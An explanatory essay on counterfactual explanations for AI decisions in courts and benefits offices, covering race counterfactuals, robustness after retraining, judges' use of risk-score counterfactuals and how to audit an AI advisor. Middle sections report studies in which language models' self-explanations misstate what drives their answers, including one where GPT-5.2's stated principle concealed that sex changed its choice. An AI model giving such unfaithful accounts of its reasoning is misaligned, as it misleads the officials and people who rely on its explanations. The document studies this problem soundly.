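The legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, thinks the whole approach rests on a mistake. It looks for a "treatment effect of race", as if race were a drug that one of two identical patients had taken. She objects to this understanding of what race is, whereas the usual objection is that nobody can change a person's race at the moment of a police stop. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023) restates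 her objection that the approach treats race as a matter of skin or appearance, when it is a social category that shapes much of a person's life.

A defendant has three earlier arrests and belongs to a group that the police stop unusually often. An auditor changes his ethnicity in the file but keeps the arrests. The file now describes a man with the same record from a group that is stopped less often, so his three arrests might well reflect more offending. It is therefore unclear why he should be the one who counts as "otherwise identical" to the defendant.

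Kohler-Hausmann also argues that discrimination is a "thick ethical concept", one that both describes an action and evaluates it. A causal comparison alone therefore cannot detect discrimination. Detecting it also requires an account of the social practices that make up a category such as sex or ethnicity, and a moral theory of how people in that category should be treated.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) argue in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* that if social categories can't be manipulated in this way, there may be no fact about what would have happened to a woman "if she had been white". They propose principles for stating the assumptions behind counterfactuals, rather than rejecting them altogether. An auditor who followed this advice would write down whether "ethnicity" in her test means an official entry, a name or a way of speaking, and why she kept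 the other facts fixed.

A good defense of the simple swap is that it tests only how a program responds to an entry in a file. The auditor can change that entry and rerun the program without having to imagine the defendant with another life or decide what race is. Researchers often say something similar about human decision-makers. According to Lily Hu, a philosopher, and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), the predominant view in causal inference is that the effect of race is the effect of perceiving it, and this effect is commonly equated with disparate treatment, one form of discrimination.

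The reply doesn't work for counterfactual fairness, which depends on a view about what the woman's address would have been if she had belonged to another group. The simple swap avoids this question, the hardest one about race, but misses the effect of her postcode. Detecting that effect with counterfactual fairness requires answering the question.

The reply also fails to answer the point about evaluation. A correct benefits system treats a man of 62 and a woman of 62 differently, and changing the sex in the file would reveal this difference just as it would reveal prejudice. The auditor needs the law on pension age to know that the difference is lawful. Hu and colleagues relied on the law in the same way when they removed bribery cases before varying occupation.

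### What each result establishes

If changing the recorded ethnicity changes the output repeatedly over many runs, and by more than harmless edits do, the auditor knows that the system responds to that entry in files like these. If the law forbids any use of ethnicity, she has strong evidence of direct discrimination, even if she doesn't know why the system responds. She can't yet tell how many people it has harmed, because the tested files may differ from the court's real caseload. A defendant whose sentence changes in a single rerun has much weaker evidence, because the change may be due to chance.

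If changing a claimant's religion in the file doesn't change the AI's advice, the auditor knows only that religion had no effect large enough for her to detect in the cases she chose. She should use claimants who meet every condition, because a second ground for refusal, such as being under pension age, can hide the AI's use of religion.

Even then, a system that decides by postcode will pass the test. The auditor can detect this by changing the postcode, as long as the new address is also at a lawful distance from the hospital. But she has to suspect the postcode first, and a long written file contains many other details she might suspect. If the office knows its claimants' ethnicity, she could also compare refusal rates between ethnic groups among people in the same legal position. That would show her that something is wrong, but not what is causing it.

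## Can the explanation itself be wrong?

An auditor who doesn't know which detail to suspect could ask what would have changed a refusal, and the answer might reveal that the postcode mattered. This works only if the answer is correct. A program that searches for a counterfactual can run the model on the altered file, so its answer should at least be true of the current version of the model. But there may be hundreds of other true answers, and the next update may make this one false. A language model can produce an explanation of what would have changed its answer without being run on the altered file, so the explanation may be false even before any update.

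### Hundreds of true answers

The defendant with the invented risk score is 24 and has two missed hearings and a pending charge. Suppose a search allows any age from 18 to 80, up to two missed hearings, and a pending charge or none. His file has 378 possible versions, and 325 of them score below the high-risk line. Each of the 325 is a true counterfactual, although most change more than necessary. One more yes-or-no fact in the file would double the number of versions. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) warns that the number of possible counterfactuals can quickly become very large in realistic applications.

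Different methods can also give widely different answers, particularly when they optimise for different qualities, such as closeness to the original case or resemblance to real cases, according to *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026). Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, ran eight methods on the same unfavourable decisions from a credit dataset. On average, the most cautious method's answers were almost four times as far from the original cases as the least cautious method's.

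These answers can all be true, so the disagreement doesn't mean that any of the methods is faulty. But it gives whoever writes the explanation even more answers to choose from, and a developer can build a system so that its explanations look better than its conduct.

### A small difference between two defendants

An explanation can also change completely when the case hardly changes. Suppose the program divides age by 10 when it measures distance, and may change either the defendant's record or his age, but not both. For a man of 24, the nearest change is to his record, which is 2 away, compared with 2.1 for an age of 45. For a man of 26 with the same record, an age of 45 is only 1.9 away, so the nearest change is to his age. The two men have almost the same score, 1.0 and 0.9, but the first man's letter cites his record and the second man's cites his age.

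The explanation jumps even though nothing is wrong with the score. The program reports only the nearest change, so when two changes are almost equally near, a small difference decides which one it reports. A letter that listed both would avoid the jump. The line between outcomes can be far more irregular in a neural network than in this score, so it may be harder to see when two very different changes are almost equally near.

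The nearest counterfactual also leaves little room for error, because the search looks for a case just across the line. At 45 the defendant would score −0.05, but at 44 he would still be high risk. A claimant told by letter that they would have qualified with savings of £2,999 could lose the benefit again over a few pounds of interest. *Generally-Occurring Model Change for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) distinguishes these two problems, changes in the original case and changes in the counterfactual, from changes in the model.

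### When is a counterfactual an adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) points out that searching for an adversarial example and searching for a counterfactual both mean looking for an input as close as possible to the original that the network puts in a different class. The paper asks why people then regard the counterfactual as an explanation and the adversarial example as a trick.

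Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identified conditions under which popular methods for generating counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are equivalent. They also derived limits on how far apart the two kinds of solution can be, and checked those limits on real data.

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that counterfactuals and adversarial examples differ in how far the altered input can be from the original and in their relation to the true label (the correct answer for the altered input). An adversarial example has to make the model give a wrong answer, whereas a counterfactual only has to change the output.

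For the hospital benefit, the law determines the correct output. If the network grants the benefit when the woman's age is changed from 58 to 60, its new output is correct. If it instead grants the benefit when her age stays at 58 and a few of the 52 irrelevant entries are changed slightly, the statement "with these entries, you would have received the benefit" is true of the network. But the law still requires a refusal, so the altered claim is an adversarial example.

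The claimant can't lawfully act on such an explanation, but it is useful to an auditor because the search has found a should-not-change test that the advisor fails. The auditor will notice the failure only if she compares each altered case with the law.

### After the office retrains the model

A person may need months to act on an explanation, and the office may update the model in the meantime. Suppose the office refits the risk score to newer data, which changes the constant from −1 to −0.5 and leaves everything else the same.

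| Version of the defendant's file | Original score | Score after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| No missed hearings | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| One missed hearing, no pending charge | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| Age 45 | −0.05 | 0.45 |

His letter is now false if it mentioned one missed hearing and no pending charge, because that version of his file is now high risk, but it still holds if it mentioned no missed hearings. Both changes were at a distance of 2, so distance could not be used to predict which explanation would fail. How far each version scored below the high-risk threshold was a better guide.

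The update also affects advice to wait. With the charge dropped and no more missed hearings, he would now stop being high risk at 43 instead of 33.

*Setting the Right Expectations* (2023) uses the name "unfortunate counterfactual event" for advice that an update invalidates. *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020) proves that there is a trade-off between the effort the advised change takes and the risk that an update will invalidate the advice. It also proves that when the data change, some of this risk can remain whatever method is used.

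Kostrzewa and Zięba measured how often counterfactuals still work after a network changes. They trained five neural networks on each of four datasets, two medical, one about wine and one about credit. They then made 200 changed versions of each network, using eight methods such as starting the training from different random weights, adding or removing data, or slightly altering the finished weights. Only 52% to 68% of the counterfactuals from a standard search like that of Wachter and colleagues still worked on the changed networks, depending on the dataset.

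None of this data comes from legal cases, so the rates don't carry over to a court. Under a rule like the one for the hospital benefit, the explanation "At 60 you would have received the benefit" should stay true until the law changes, however often the model is updated. If an update makes it false before then, the updated model is wrong.

### Why equally accurate models disagree about one person

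Even without new data, a developer could have ended up with a different model. Here is a rival to the invented risk score:

z = 0.45 × missed hearings + 1.3 × pending charge − 0.05 × (age − 20) − 1

Suppose that every past defendant in the data had either two missed hearings and a pending charge, or neither. The two scores then give each of them the same number, so the scores are equally accurate whatever those defendants went on to do. A 24-year-old man then arrives with two missed hearings and no pending charge. The original score gives him 0.4, which is high risk, and the rival gives him −0.3, which is not. We can't tell from the data which is right, because no past defendant had two missed hearings without a pending charge.

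Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, define the set of all such good models, known as the Rashomon set. It contains every model M′ whose loss, a measure of its error, exceeds that of the deployed model M by no more than a small amount ε:

L(M′) − L(M) ≤ ε

Chance can decide which model in the set an office gets. Kostrzewa and Zięba's five credit networks differed only in their random starting weights. Their accuracy, averaged over the two outcomes, ranged from 72.7% to 73.5%. Across the four datasets, a new random start changed 4.6% of test-case predictions on average.

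Retraining a model affects counterfactuals much more than ordinary predictions. On the breast cancer data, retraining from a new random start invalidated half of the counterfactuals found by the standard search, partly because they lie close to the line between outcomes, where models differ most. A counterfactual may also describe a kind of person who is missing from the data.

The original defendant, who has two missed hearings and a charge, gets 1.0 on both scores. Under the first, having no missed hearings would have kept him from being rated high risk, but dropping the charge would not. Under the rival, the reverse is true. The office can truthfully tell him what would have changed the score it uses, but not that the record of past defendants shows his missed hearings to be more important than his charge. *Counterfactual Explanations Under Model Multiplicity and Their Use in Computational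 Argumentation* (2025) starts from the same difficulty, that it isn't obvious which counterfactual to give when different models perform equally well.

### Explanations that hold for many models

One remedy is to look for a change that would work under a whole set of models. In the definition that Ganesh and colleagues give, the program looks for the altered case x′ with the smallest distance d(x, x′) for which

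Prob[M′(x′) = favourable] ≥ p

Here M′ is a model drawn at random from a set of models that might replace the current one. If p = 1, the change must work under all of them.

The program can change only the defendant's record, and it checks each change against three risk scores, the original, the updated one and the rival. If p = 1, a change must work under all three, and neither of the changes at a distance of 2 does. "No missed hearings" fails under the rival, and "one missed hearing, no pending charge" fails under the update. The defendant would need no missed hearings and no pending charge, at a distance of 3. If p is two thirds, a change needs to work under only two of the scores, so both of the nearer changes qualify again.

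Kostrzewa and Zięba found a similar drawback. APΔS tests small random changes to the model's weights. RobX makes small random changes to the altered case, and moves the case towards a real favourable one until the model's output is stable. The table gives the percentage of counterfactuals that remained valid across all eight kinds of change, with the average distance in brackets. The distance is the average change per feature, scaled by the MAD.

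| Data | Standard search | APΔS | RobX, milder setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 67.8% (1.16) | 58.5% (0.69) | 99.9% (1.92) |
| Diabetes | 58.6% (0.45) | 83.5% (0.28) | 100.0% (1.36) |
| Wine quality | 60.2% (0.31) | 95.7% (0.24) | 99.9% (0.80) |
| Credit | 52.1% (0.44) | 94.7% (0.36) | 100.0% (0.96) |

RobX almost eliminated the failures, but its changes were 1.7 to 3 times as large as those of the standard search. A stricter setting made them up to 5.2 times as large but prevented few additional failures, since hardly any were left. APΔS found smaller changes than the standard search on all four datasets, and more of its changes survived on three of them. Some of the standard search's fragility therefore seems to come from the search itself, not from staying close to the original case.

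A method's guarantee covers only the kind of model update it assumes. On the breast cancer data, 94% of APΔS's counterfactuals survived small changes to the weights, but only 11% survived a new random start. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, notes that researchers usually define model changes as changes to a model's parameters but not its architecture. A guarantee based on that definition would not cover an office that replaces its system with another company's product.

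The comparison also included ROAR-LIME, which searches for counterfactuals on a simplified copy of the model. On the wine data, 27% of its counterfactuals did not change the real model's output even before any update. Running the real model once on each altered case would have shown that these explanations were false.

Ganesh and colleagues think robust advice has another drawback, because it pushes people towards regions of the data where favourable outcomes dominate, and these tend to reflect how the majority behaves. That leaves individuals fewer options, and the researchers argue that this disproportionately harms underrepresented groups. They object to placing the whole burden on the person who has to make the change. Developers updating a system usually have several equally good models to choose from, and they could choose one that keeps more of the earlier advice valid. This is a sensible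 proposal for a lender, but a court would first have to ask which of the models follows the law.

An auditor usually has little use for the longer distance, because she wants to know where this model's decision boundary lies, and she learns less about that from a change that goes well past it. The longer distance is more useful to the defendant, who wants advice that will still hold next year.

### Asking a language model what would have changed its answer

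An official can ask a language model which changes to the facts would have reversed its answer, rather than searching for them. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether the reply is true. They first asked a model for a prediction, for example whether a person of a given age and education earned more than $50,000 a year. They then asked it to change the facts so that it would have predicted the opposite. Finally, they gave the same model the changed facts in a new conversation, where it could not see its earlier answer.

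They used three simple tasks, about income, house prices and heart disease, each with two to four features. They ran the model on every possible combination of feature values, so they knew exactly where its answer changed. They could therefore tell whether a proposed change was valid and how much further it went than necessary. They expressed the excess as a fraction of the greatest distance between any two cases in the data.

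When the researchers asked for any change that would reverse the prediction, the seven models usually gave a valid one, but it was far larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 gave a valid change every time, but overshot by 0.16 on income, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease. To explain what would have made a house worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the data in 46% of cases. An equivalent reply about the hospital benefit would be that a 90-year-old with no savings would have received it, which may well be true but doesn't show that the pension age is 60.

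When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models often proposed changes that were too small. On the income task, average validity fell from 97% to 36%. Only about 40% of o3's answers were valid, although those overshot by no more than 0.02. Across all models and tasks, only 15% of the proposed changes were the smallest possible. A model that behaved this way with the benefit might tell the 58-year-old woman that she would have received it at 59, and then refuse the claim when somebody entered that age.

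Mayne and colleagues found evidence against two possible explanations for the models' errors. An inability to measure distance does not seem to be the cause, since o3 picked the nearest of four cases every time in a separate test. Most of the errors also don't seem to arise because a model's answers near the decision boundary are too unstable for any reply to be right. When the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of its invalid changes failed under every wording.

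A likelier cause is that the models weren't predicting their own behavior. The researchers read 30 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 70B, which often referred to some other model's decision line and never checked whether the change would reverse its own answer. Telling it to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21% to 23%. The researchers note that standard training doesn't reward a model for predicting how it would behave in another conversation.

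The tasks were much simpler than a legal file, and the researchers expect more features to make the problem harder. Developers have released stronger models since, but among the seven tested, the more capable models did not clearly do better.

### Do the explanations help others predict the model?

An explanation may reveal something about how a model decides even if it misses the exact point at which the answer changes. Researchers test this by measuring counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an observer who has seen the model's answer to one question can predict its answer to an altered version. If the observer predicts better with the model's explanation than without it, the explanation has conveyed something useful.

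Hong and Roth (2026) reported such a test with 28 people in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* Participants saw a general-knowledge question and GPT-4's yes-or-no answer, then predicted how GPT-4 would answer a related question, first without its explanation and then with it. In one example, the first question is whether a cheetah could outrun a car and the second is whether it could outrun a sports car.

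Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. A gain this small over 700 questions could be due to chance or to seeing the questions a second time. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. When language models made the predictions instead, explanations improved accuracy by about 15 percentage points for the stronger model and 30 for the weaker one.

The participants' notes suggest that an explanation helps when it states a criterion they can apply directly to the second question. Participants did worse when that question changed a condition the explanation had not mentioned, and some abandoned a correct guess because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail. Hong and Roth do not claim that the explanations are faithful.

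The best evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases about health, business and ethics. Most of the cases came from real datasets, and the two in a pair usually differed in one or two facts. Five language models, some of them also among the 18, predicted the answers. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

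gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. Every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11% to 37%.

The researchers then replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations still did slightly better, which suggests that they contain information other models lack. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. In all five families, the replacements produced at least 88% of the gain, so most of it came from a plausible account of the answer and not from information that only the original model had about itself.

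In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, an explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one such case, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Only the swapped case revealed that sex mattered, since the first explanation gave no hint of it.

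The researchers conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the most relevant facts, and are not generally hiding bias. In the income task, misleading explanations were more common when the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age. The average gain was lowest for moral dilemmas, at 6%, compared with 43% for predicting diabetes. Legal decisions often involve value judgments too, so the diabetes figure may be a poor guide to them.

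The 2025 and 2026 studies test different kinds of knowledge, so their results are compatible. "Your age counted against you" would help an observer predict that an older claimant will do better, even if the model can't identify the age at which its answer would change. An official can use such an explanation as a lead, but to find out whether a specific change would have reversed the ruling, she has to edit the file and run the model on it.

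## Do explanations help judges and parties assess the advice?

Even a counterfactual confirmed by running the altered file through the advisor can't improve a ruling unless the judge understands it and sees a use for it. Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, showed such counterfactuals to eight sitting judges in two American states. The judges at first mistook the hypothetical changes for facts, and they ignored the counterfactuals once they understood them.

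### Eight judges and the Public Safety Assessment

All eight judges worked in districts that use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score for defendants awaiting trial. It uses nine facts: the defendant's age, any pending charge, and seven measures of his criminal history, such as missed hearings. From these it calculates two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk that he will miss a hearing and one for the risk of a new arrest. It also flags a high risk of arrest for violence. Each jurisdiction uses its own table to turn the results into a recommendation, which the judge can reject.

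Because there were only nine facts, the researchers could try every combination instead of searching for the nearest change. They listed every change to a single fact that would have led to a different recommendation. The list left out changes to several facts at once, so if either of two facts was enough to keep the recommendation the same, neither would have appeared on it.

The researchers based fictional defendants on the records of real cases in an Iowa county. Each judge read a file with the PSA's recommendation, on a scale from A (least restrictive) to F, and chose release conditions while thinking aloud. The judge then saw the list of counterfactuals and could revise the decision. In video sessions of about an hour, the judges completed 4.4 cases on average.

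The judges almost always treated the hypothetical changes as real. One saw a version with one missed hearing instead of two and asked whether that was now the man's record. Several were confused when the list included changes in both directions, because the same man couldn't be both a better and a worse risk. If a judge made this mistake and detained someone over a conviction that existed only in the explanation, the researchers think it would probably violate due process.

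When the researchers explained that nothing about the defendant had changed, the judges went back to their original decisions. One judge said the list only made them more convinced they had been right.

The first four judges had received a short tutorial and answered comprehension questions. For the other four, the researchers added a live presentation with concrete suggestions for using the counterfactuals, and asked the judges to explain them back. All four could, but they still ignored the lists when deciding cases.

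### Were the judges right to ignore the list?

The judges were right about the ruling. Whether to release a man depends on what he has done and is likely to do, and a conviction he doesn't have is no reason to detain him. But the list was also evidence about the PSA, and a judge can use such evidence to decide how much weight to give a recommendation.

Suppose a defendant's only pending charge is for travelling without a ticket, and the list shows that without that charge the recommendation would have been B instead of D. The PSA treats every pending charge alike, however serious. The judge knows what this one is for, so she has a good reason to think D is too strict. Several judges in the study came close to this objection when they asked what the hypothetical charge was. But they wanted to know so they could judge the defendant, and didn't notice that the answer would not have changed the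 PSA's recommendation.

One judge did describe a similar use. If a man had missed hearings more than two years ago but had since gone through treatment and turned his life around, the judge might want to discount the old absences, and the counterfactual would show how much the recommendation depended on them. The judge thought this would work better in a courtroom, where the lawyers could supply the background, than on paper.

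The same judge said that a jump of several steps from one changed fact would raise questions about the PSA's calculations. Those questions are reasonable, but a large jump isn't always an error. The hospital benefit goes from nothing to the full amount when a woman turns 60, as the law requires. The judge also said that such a jump might mean the original recommendation was not restrictive enough. A defendant could then face stricter conditions because of how the PSA would have treated something he never did.

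Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training caused the difficulty. Judges learn to ask whether an injury would have happened if the defendant had acted differently, but these lists changed the defendant's past. That may be part of the reason, but the researchers also mention employment discrimination cases, in which courts do imagine a different person to learn about the decision-maker. Judges might find the lists easier to use if the lists presented the PSA as the decision-maker being examined, though the study didn't test this.

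The lists also showed only what would change the final recommendation, which wasn't what the judges had asked. One judge objected that a defendant aged 20 or under with no criminal history had scored 2 rather than 1 for the risk of a new arrest, and wanted to know why. The researchers think the likely reason was his age. "If he had been older, he would have scored 1" might have settled the matter, but the lists didn't cover changes to individual scores. Yacoby and colleagues suggest letting judges enter changes themselves and see what happens, which would at least start from something the judge wants to know.

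Eight people are a small sample, but their agreement is still some evidence. If half of all judges would use such a list, there would be only a 1 in 256 chance that eight chosen at random would all ignore it. However, the researchers recruited these eight through direct approaches and referrals, not at random. The judges also saw only one design, and their decisions had no consequences for anyone.

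The judges' accounts of their reasoning may also be inaccurate. One claimed never to look at the PSA's recommendations in court. Others said they relied mainly on the facts of the case, but also described following the recommendation when the risk was very high or very low, or for consistency. Another believed that judges had been asked to follow the PSA while officials evaluated it. One of the researchers, who had attended the training, remembered a milder message, that judges kept their discretion but nobody could evaluate the PSA if they never followed it. The judges in the study saw the recommendation before making their first decision, so it may already have influenced them.

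### What the people judged think

A losing party reads an explanation for different reasons than a judge does. Two experiments suggest that explanations make people more willing to accept a decision. UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* describes a study in which 859 UK adults imagined losing a court case decided with the help of AI. One group received an explanation of how the AI worked, another received an explanation of how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received none.

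On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, and emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation. These differences are large, but 4.22 is barely above the scale's midpoint, and both groups that received an explanation were still more inclined to appeal than not.

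The researchers attribute most of the effect to respect, which accounted for 61 to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. Explanations increased trust in the decision largely by making people feel that the court took them seriously. A court can show this respect whether or not its ruling is correct.

*Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) compared several kinds of reasons, including counterfactual ones. The 4,250 participants in Germany read official letters about a refugee's request to move, a daycare place and a university application. Some letters carried a human signature, and others stated that the decision was fully automated.

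The reasons also varied. In the daycare case, one letter said only that the office allocated places under the "applicable regulations", and another gave the general rule. Two more gave the rule and an individual reason. The counterfactual letter told the mother she could have received an offer if she had considered centres further away, and the causal letter told her the centres she had chosen were full. The table shows how much each kind of letter raised fairness ratings, on a seven-point scale, compared with a letter that gave no reasons.

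| Reasons in the letter | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Applicable regulations" only | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| General rule | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| General rule and counterfactual reason | 0.74 | 1.10 |
| General rule and causal reason | 0.82 | 1.22 |

Participants rated automated decisions less fair than human ones in every row, but giving individual reasons reduced the difference to about 0.2 points, compared with more than 0.47 for the other letters. Counterfactual and causal reasons did about equally well across the three cases. But in the daycare case, people rated the causal letter fairer, perhaps because the counterfactual one seemed to blame the mother for her choices.

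The first row matters most for anyone who wants to use fairness ratings as evidence that explanations work. A reference to the applicable regulations contains nothing about the mother's case, so it can't help her find a mistake, yet it raised the ratings. When a human decided university admissions, a letter with only this reference did about as well as one with individual reasons and better than one with the general rule.

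### Trust in right and wrong advice

Neither experiment shows whether people became better at recognising a bad decision. Two women might both be refused the hospital benefit, one lawfully because she is 58, the other because of her postcode, although she is 70 and meets every condition. If a polite explanation makes both less likely to appeal, it spares the first a pointless appeal, but the second may lose her benefit. The explanation would still look successful if the results were averaged across both women.

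To measure how well people detect wrong advice, an experimenter has to include advice known to be wrong and report separately how often people follow right and wrong advice. In this invented example, officials review 100 recommendations to grant or refuse the benefit, 80 of them right and 20 wrong.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed | 56 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
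| Wrong recommendations followed | 8 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Correct decisions overall | 68 | 76 |

The explanations increase the number of correct decisions from 68 to 76, but the officials also accept twice as many wrong recommendations. They trust the advice more, which improves their overall result only because most of the advice is right. If half the recommendations were wrong and the officials followed right and wrong advice at the same rates as they do here, the explanations would reduce the number of correct decisions from 65 to 55.

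Experiments outside the courts show that explanations can increase trust in a recommendation even when it is incorrect. Yacoby and colleagues cite two such studies from 2021, by Bansal and colleagues and by Jacobs and colleagues. They also cite earlier work by Lai and Tan for the same effect with explanations that misrepresent how the algorithm works. In a related result, GPT-4's explanations raised people's confidence in predicting its answers far more than their accuracy.

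Reliance can also vary with the defendant's race, which an average rate of agreement would not show either. According to research that Yacoby and colleagues review, lay people are more likely to raise their estimate of a defendant's risk in response to an algorithm's advice if the defendant is black. American judges often override recommendations to release people, and some studies found that they respond to the advice more harshly when the defendant is black.

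The judges study can't show whether counterfactuals help judges detect wrong recommendations, because nobody knew which of the PSA's recommendations were right. An official who decides benefit claims can check an explanation against the rule and notice, for example, that the system has ignored pension age. A judge deciding on release has no such rule, which may be another reason the lists seemed useless.

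### A thousand decisions to approve

Even an official who can recognise an error needs time to look for it. Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) reported on an October 2026 position statement from Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI in England and Wales. The statement required the responsible judge to review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work.

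Two months earlier, Vos (2026) had explained in *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* why such a rule may be hard to keep. He strongly supports using AI in legal work but opposes machine-made judicial decisions without the parties' informed consent. He argues that machine-made decisions are hard to distinguish from machine-assisted ones because AI can advise a judge much faster than the judge can check the advice. Vos expects economic and time pressures to lead "inevitably" to approval if a judge receives 1,000 decisions to approve.

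Judges in the PSA study took about an hour, including the tutorial, to think aloud through an average of 4.4 short files. At that pace, 1,000 files would take 227 hours, or nearly six working weeks. Explanations would save time only if they helped the judge decide which files to read closely, and a separate counterfactual for each file would add 1,000 explanations to her reading.

"Inevitably" may be too strong, because American judges often override risk scores. But judges can override advice without finding its errors, and the German banks that refused nearly every applicant with a low credit score show how routine agreement with a score can become. Legal Futures' *Vos* reports Vos's view that AI advice to judges on case outcomes is still some way off in common-law countries.

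Dame Victoria Sharp, another senior English judge, expects the change to be gradual. In a lecture reported in The Justice Gap's *Senior judge warns of dangers of ‘gradual drift’ towards AI justice*, she described a move from standardised summaries and risk scores to standardised outcomes. She also warned of hidden influences on a judge who is still reasoning. An explanation given with the recommendation doesn't remove these influences, and might strengthen them.

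Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, is more concerned about skill. He said that judges who stop researching, analysing and writing will lose their critical faculties (Hilborne 2026, *Sales*). Courts could then require a human to check every AI-generated judgment while eliminating the training people need to check it. He proposes protecting parts of legal training in which people must work without AI, and investing more in a smaller group of experts. Sales and Vos are making predictions, not reporting measurements, but skill clearly matters, because a benefits official can check an explanation against the rule only if she knows the rule.

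Sales also suggested that AI might make the first decision in fields such as welfare, with a human court available to review it. Many errors would then reach a judge only if the losing party challenged them. The Dublin study measured intentions in an imagined case, so it doesn't show how many real appeals an explanation would prevent. But if explanations discourage justified appeals as much as hopeless ones, the reviewing court will see fewer of the system's mistakes, such as the refusal of the 70-year-old woman.

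## What would an audit of an AI advisor have to do?

If explanations discourage people from appealing, a court or office has to look for its AI advisor's errors itself, because it cannot rely on losing parties to find them. Suppose the office that pays the hospital benefit has bought an advisor that reads a written claim, recommends granting or refusing it, and explains why.

### From the statute to the pairs

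The auditor first writes down the question the advisor answers and the law that governs it on a stated date. If women's pension age rises from 60 to 62 in April, a woman of 61 may qualify in March but not in May, and an advisor trained on older decisions may still recommend granting her the pension in May. The auditor also records the advisor's version and settings, because an update could change the results.

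Lawyers then decide which facts are material. They should write down the correct outcome for both versions of each claim before anyone sees the advisor's answers. A list of material facts isn't enough, because the same edit can change the outcome of one claim and not another.

| Original claim | Edit | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Woman of 58, meets the other conditions | Age becomes 60 | Refusal becomes a grant |
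| Woman of 58 with £3,200 in savings | Savings become £2,900 | Refusal stays |
| Man of 62, meets the other conditions | Sex becomes female | Refusal becomes a grant |
| Man of 70, meets every condition | Sex becomes female | Grant stays |
| Woman of 70, eligible, 40 miles from an in-patient | Distance becomes 60 miles | Grant becomes a refusal |
| Woman of 70, meets every condition | Religion changes | Grant stays |

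Each pair also needs a label for the legal element it tests. Chen and colleagues label their edits this way, which lets them separate kinds of error. Among groups of easily confused statutes, GPT-5.2 left out an applicable article in 39% of cases and chose a similar but wrong one in 6%. A single accuracy figure would not show that omissions were the main problem. For the benefit, the right repair for 50 failures in 1,000 pairs would depend on whether all 50 concerned distance or were spread over the six conditions.

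### Checking the explanations

The auditor can treat each of the advisor's explanations as a prediction. If the advisor tells the woman of 58 that she would have qualified at 60, the auditor changes her age to 60 and runs the claim again. The auditor should also try 59, since the explanation suggests that one more year would not have been enough.

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) describes two properties that make such checks possible. The first is local explanation, which accounts for one decision rather than the system's overall behaviour. One applicant may have been refused a loan because of her payment history and another because of her income. The second is counterfactual faithfulness, which means that the explanation is right about what caused the outcome, so an applicant refused because of her income can reasonably expect approval if her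 income rises. The researchers expect this to hold only in related situations. An explanation about a frail, elderly patient need not apply to a young cancer patient, but it should apply to a similar patient who is less frail.

They also recommend treating the explanation system as separate from the AI system it explains. For a case x, the AI system makes a prediction ŷ. The explanation system produces a rule that people can understand, and this rule makes its own prediction ỹ from the same x. The explanation is locally faithful if ỹ still matches ŷ when x changes slightly.

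Suppose the rule for the woman of 58 is "grant from 60, otherwise refuse", and the auditor tries five nearby versions of her claim. The advisor refuses at 57 and 59 and grants at 60 and 61, as the rule predicts. But when the auditor keeps her age at 58 and changes only the postcode, to another at a lawful distance, the advisor grants the benefit. The rule matches four of the five decisions but leaves out the effect of the postcode.

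Because the two systems are separate, the auditor can measure how often they agree without knowing how the advisor works, and the advisor's maker can keep the method secret. Doshi-Velez and colleagues add that a regulator could require faithful explanations in only a proportion of cases, so that the AI system could use more complex logic in the few cases that need it. That rule would suit courts badly, because a person whose case falls outside that proportion has the same right to reasons as everyone else.

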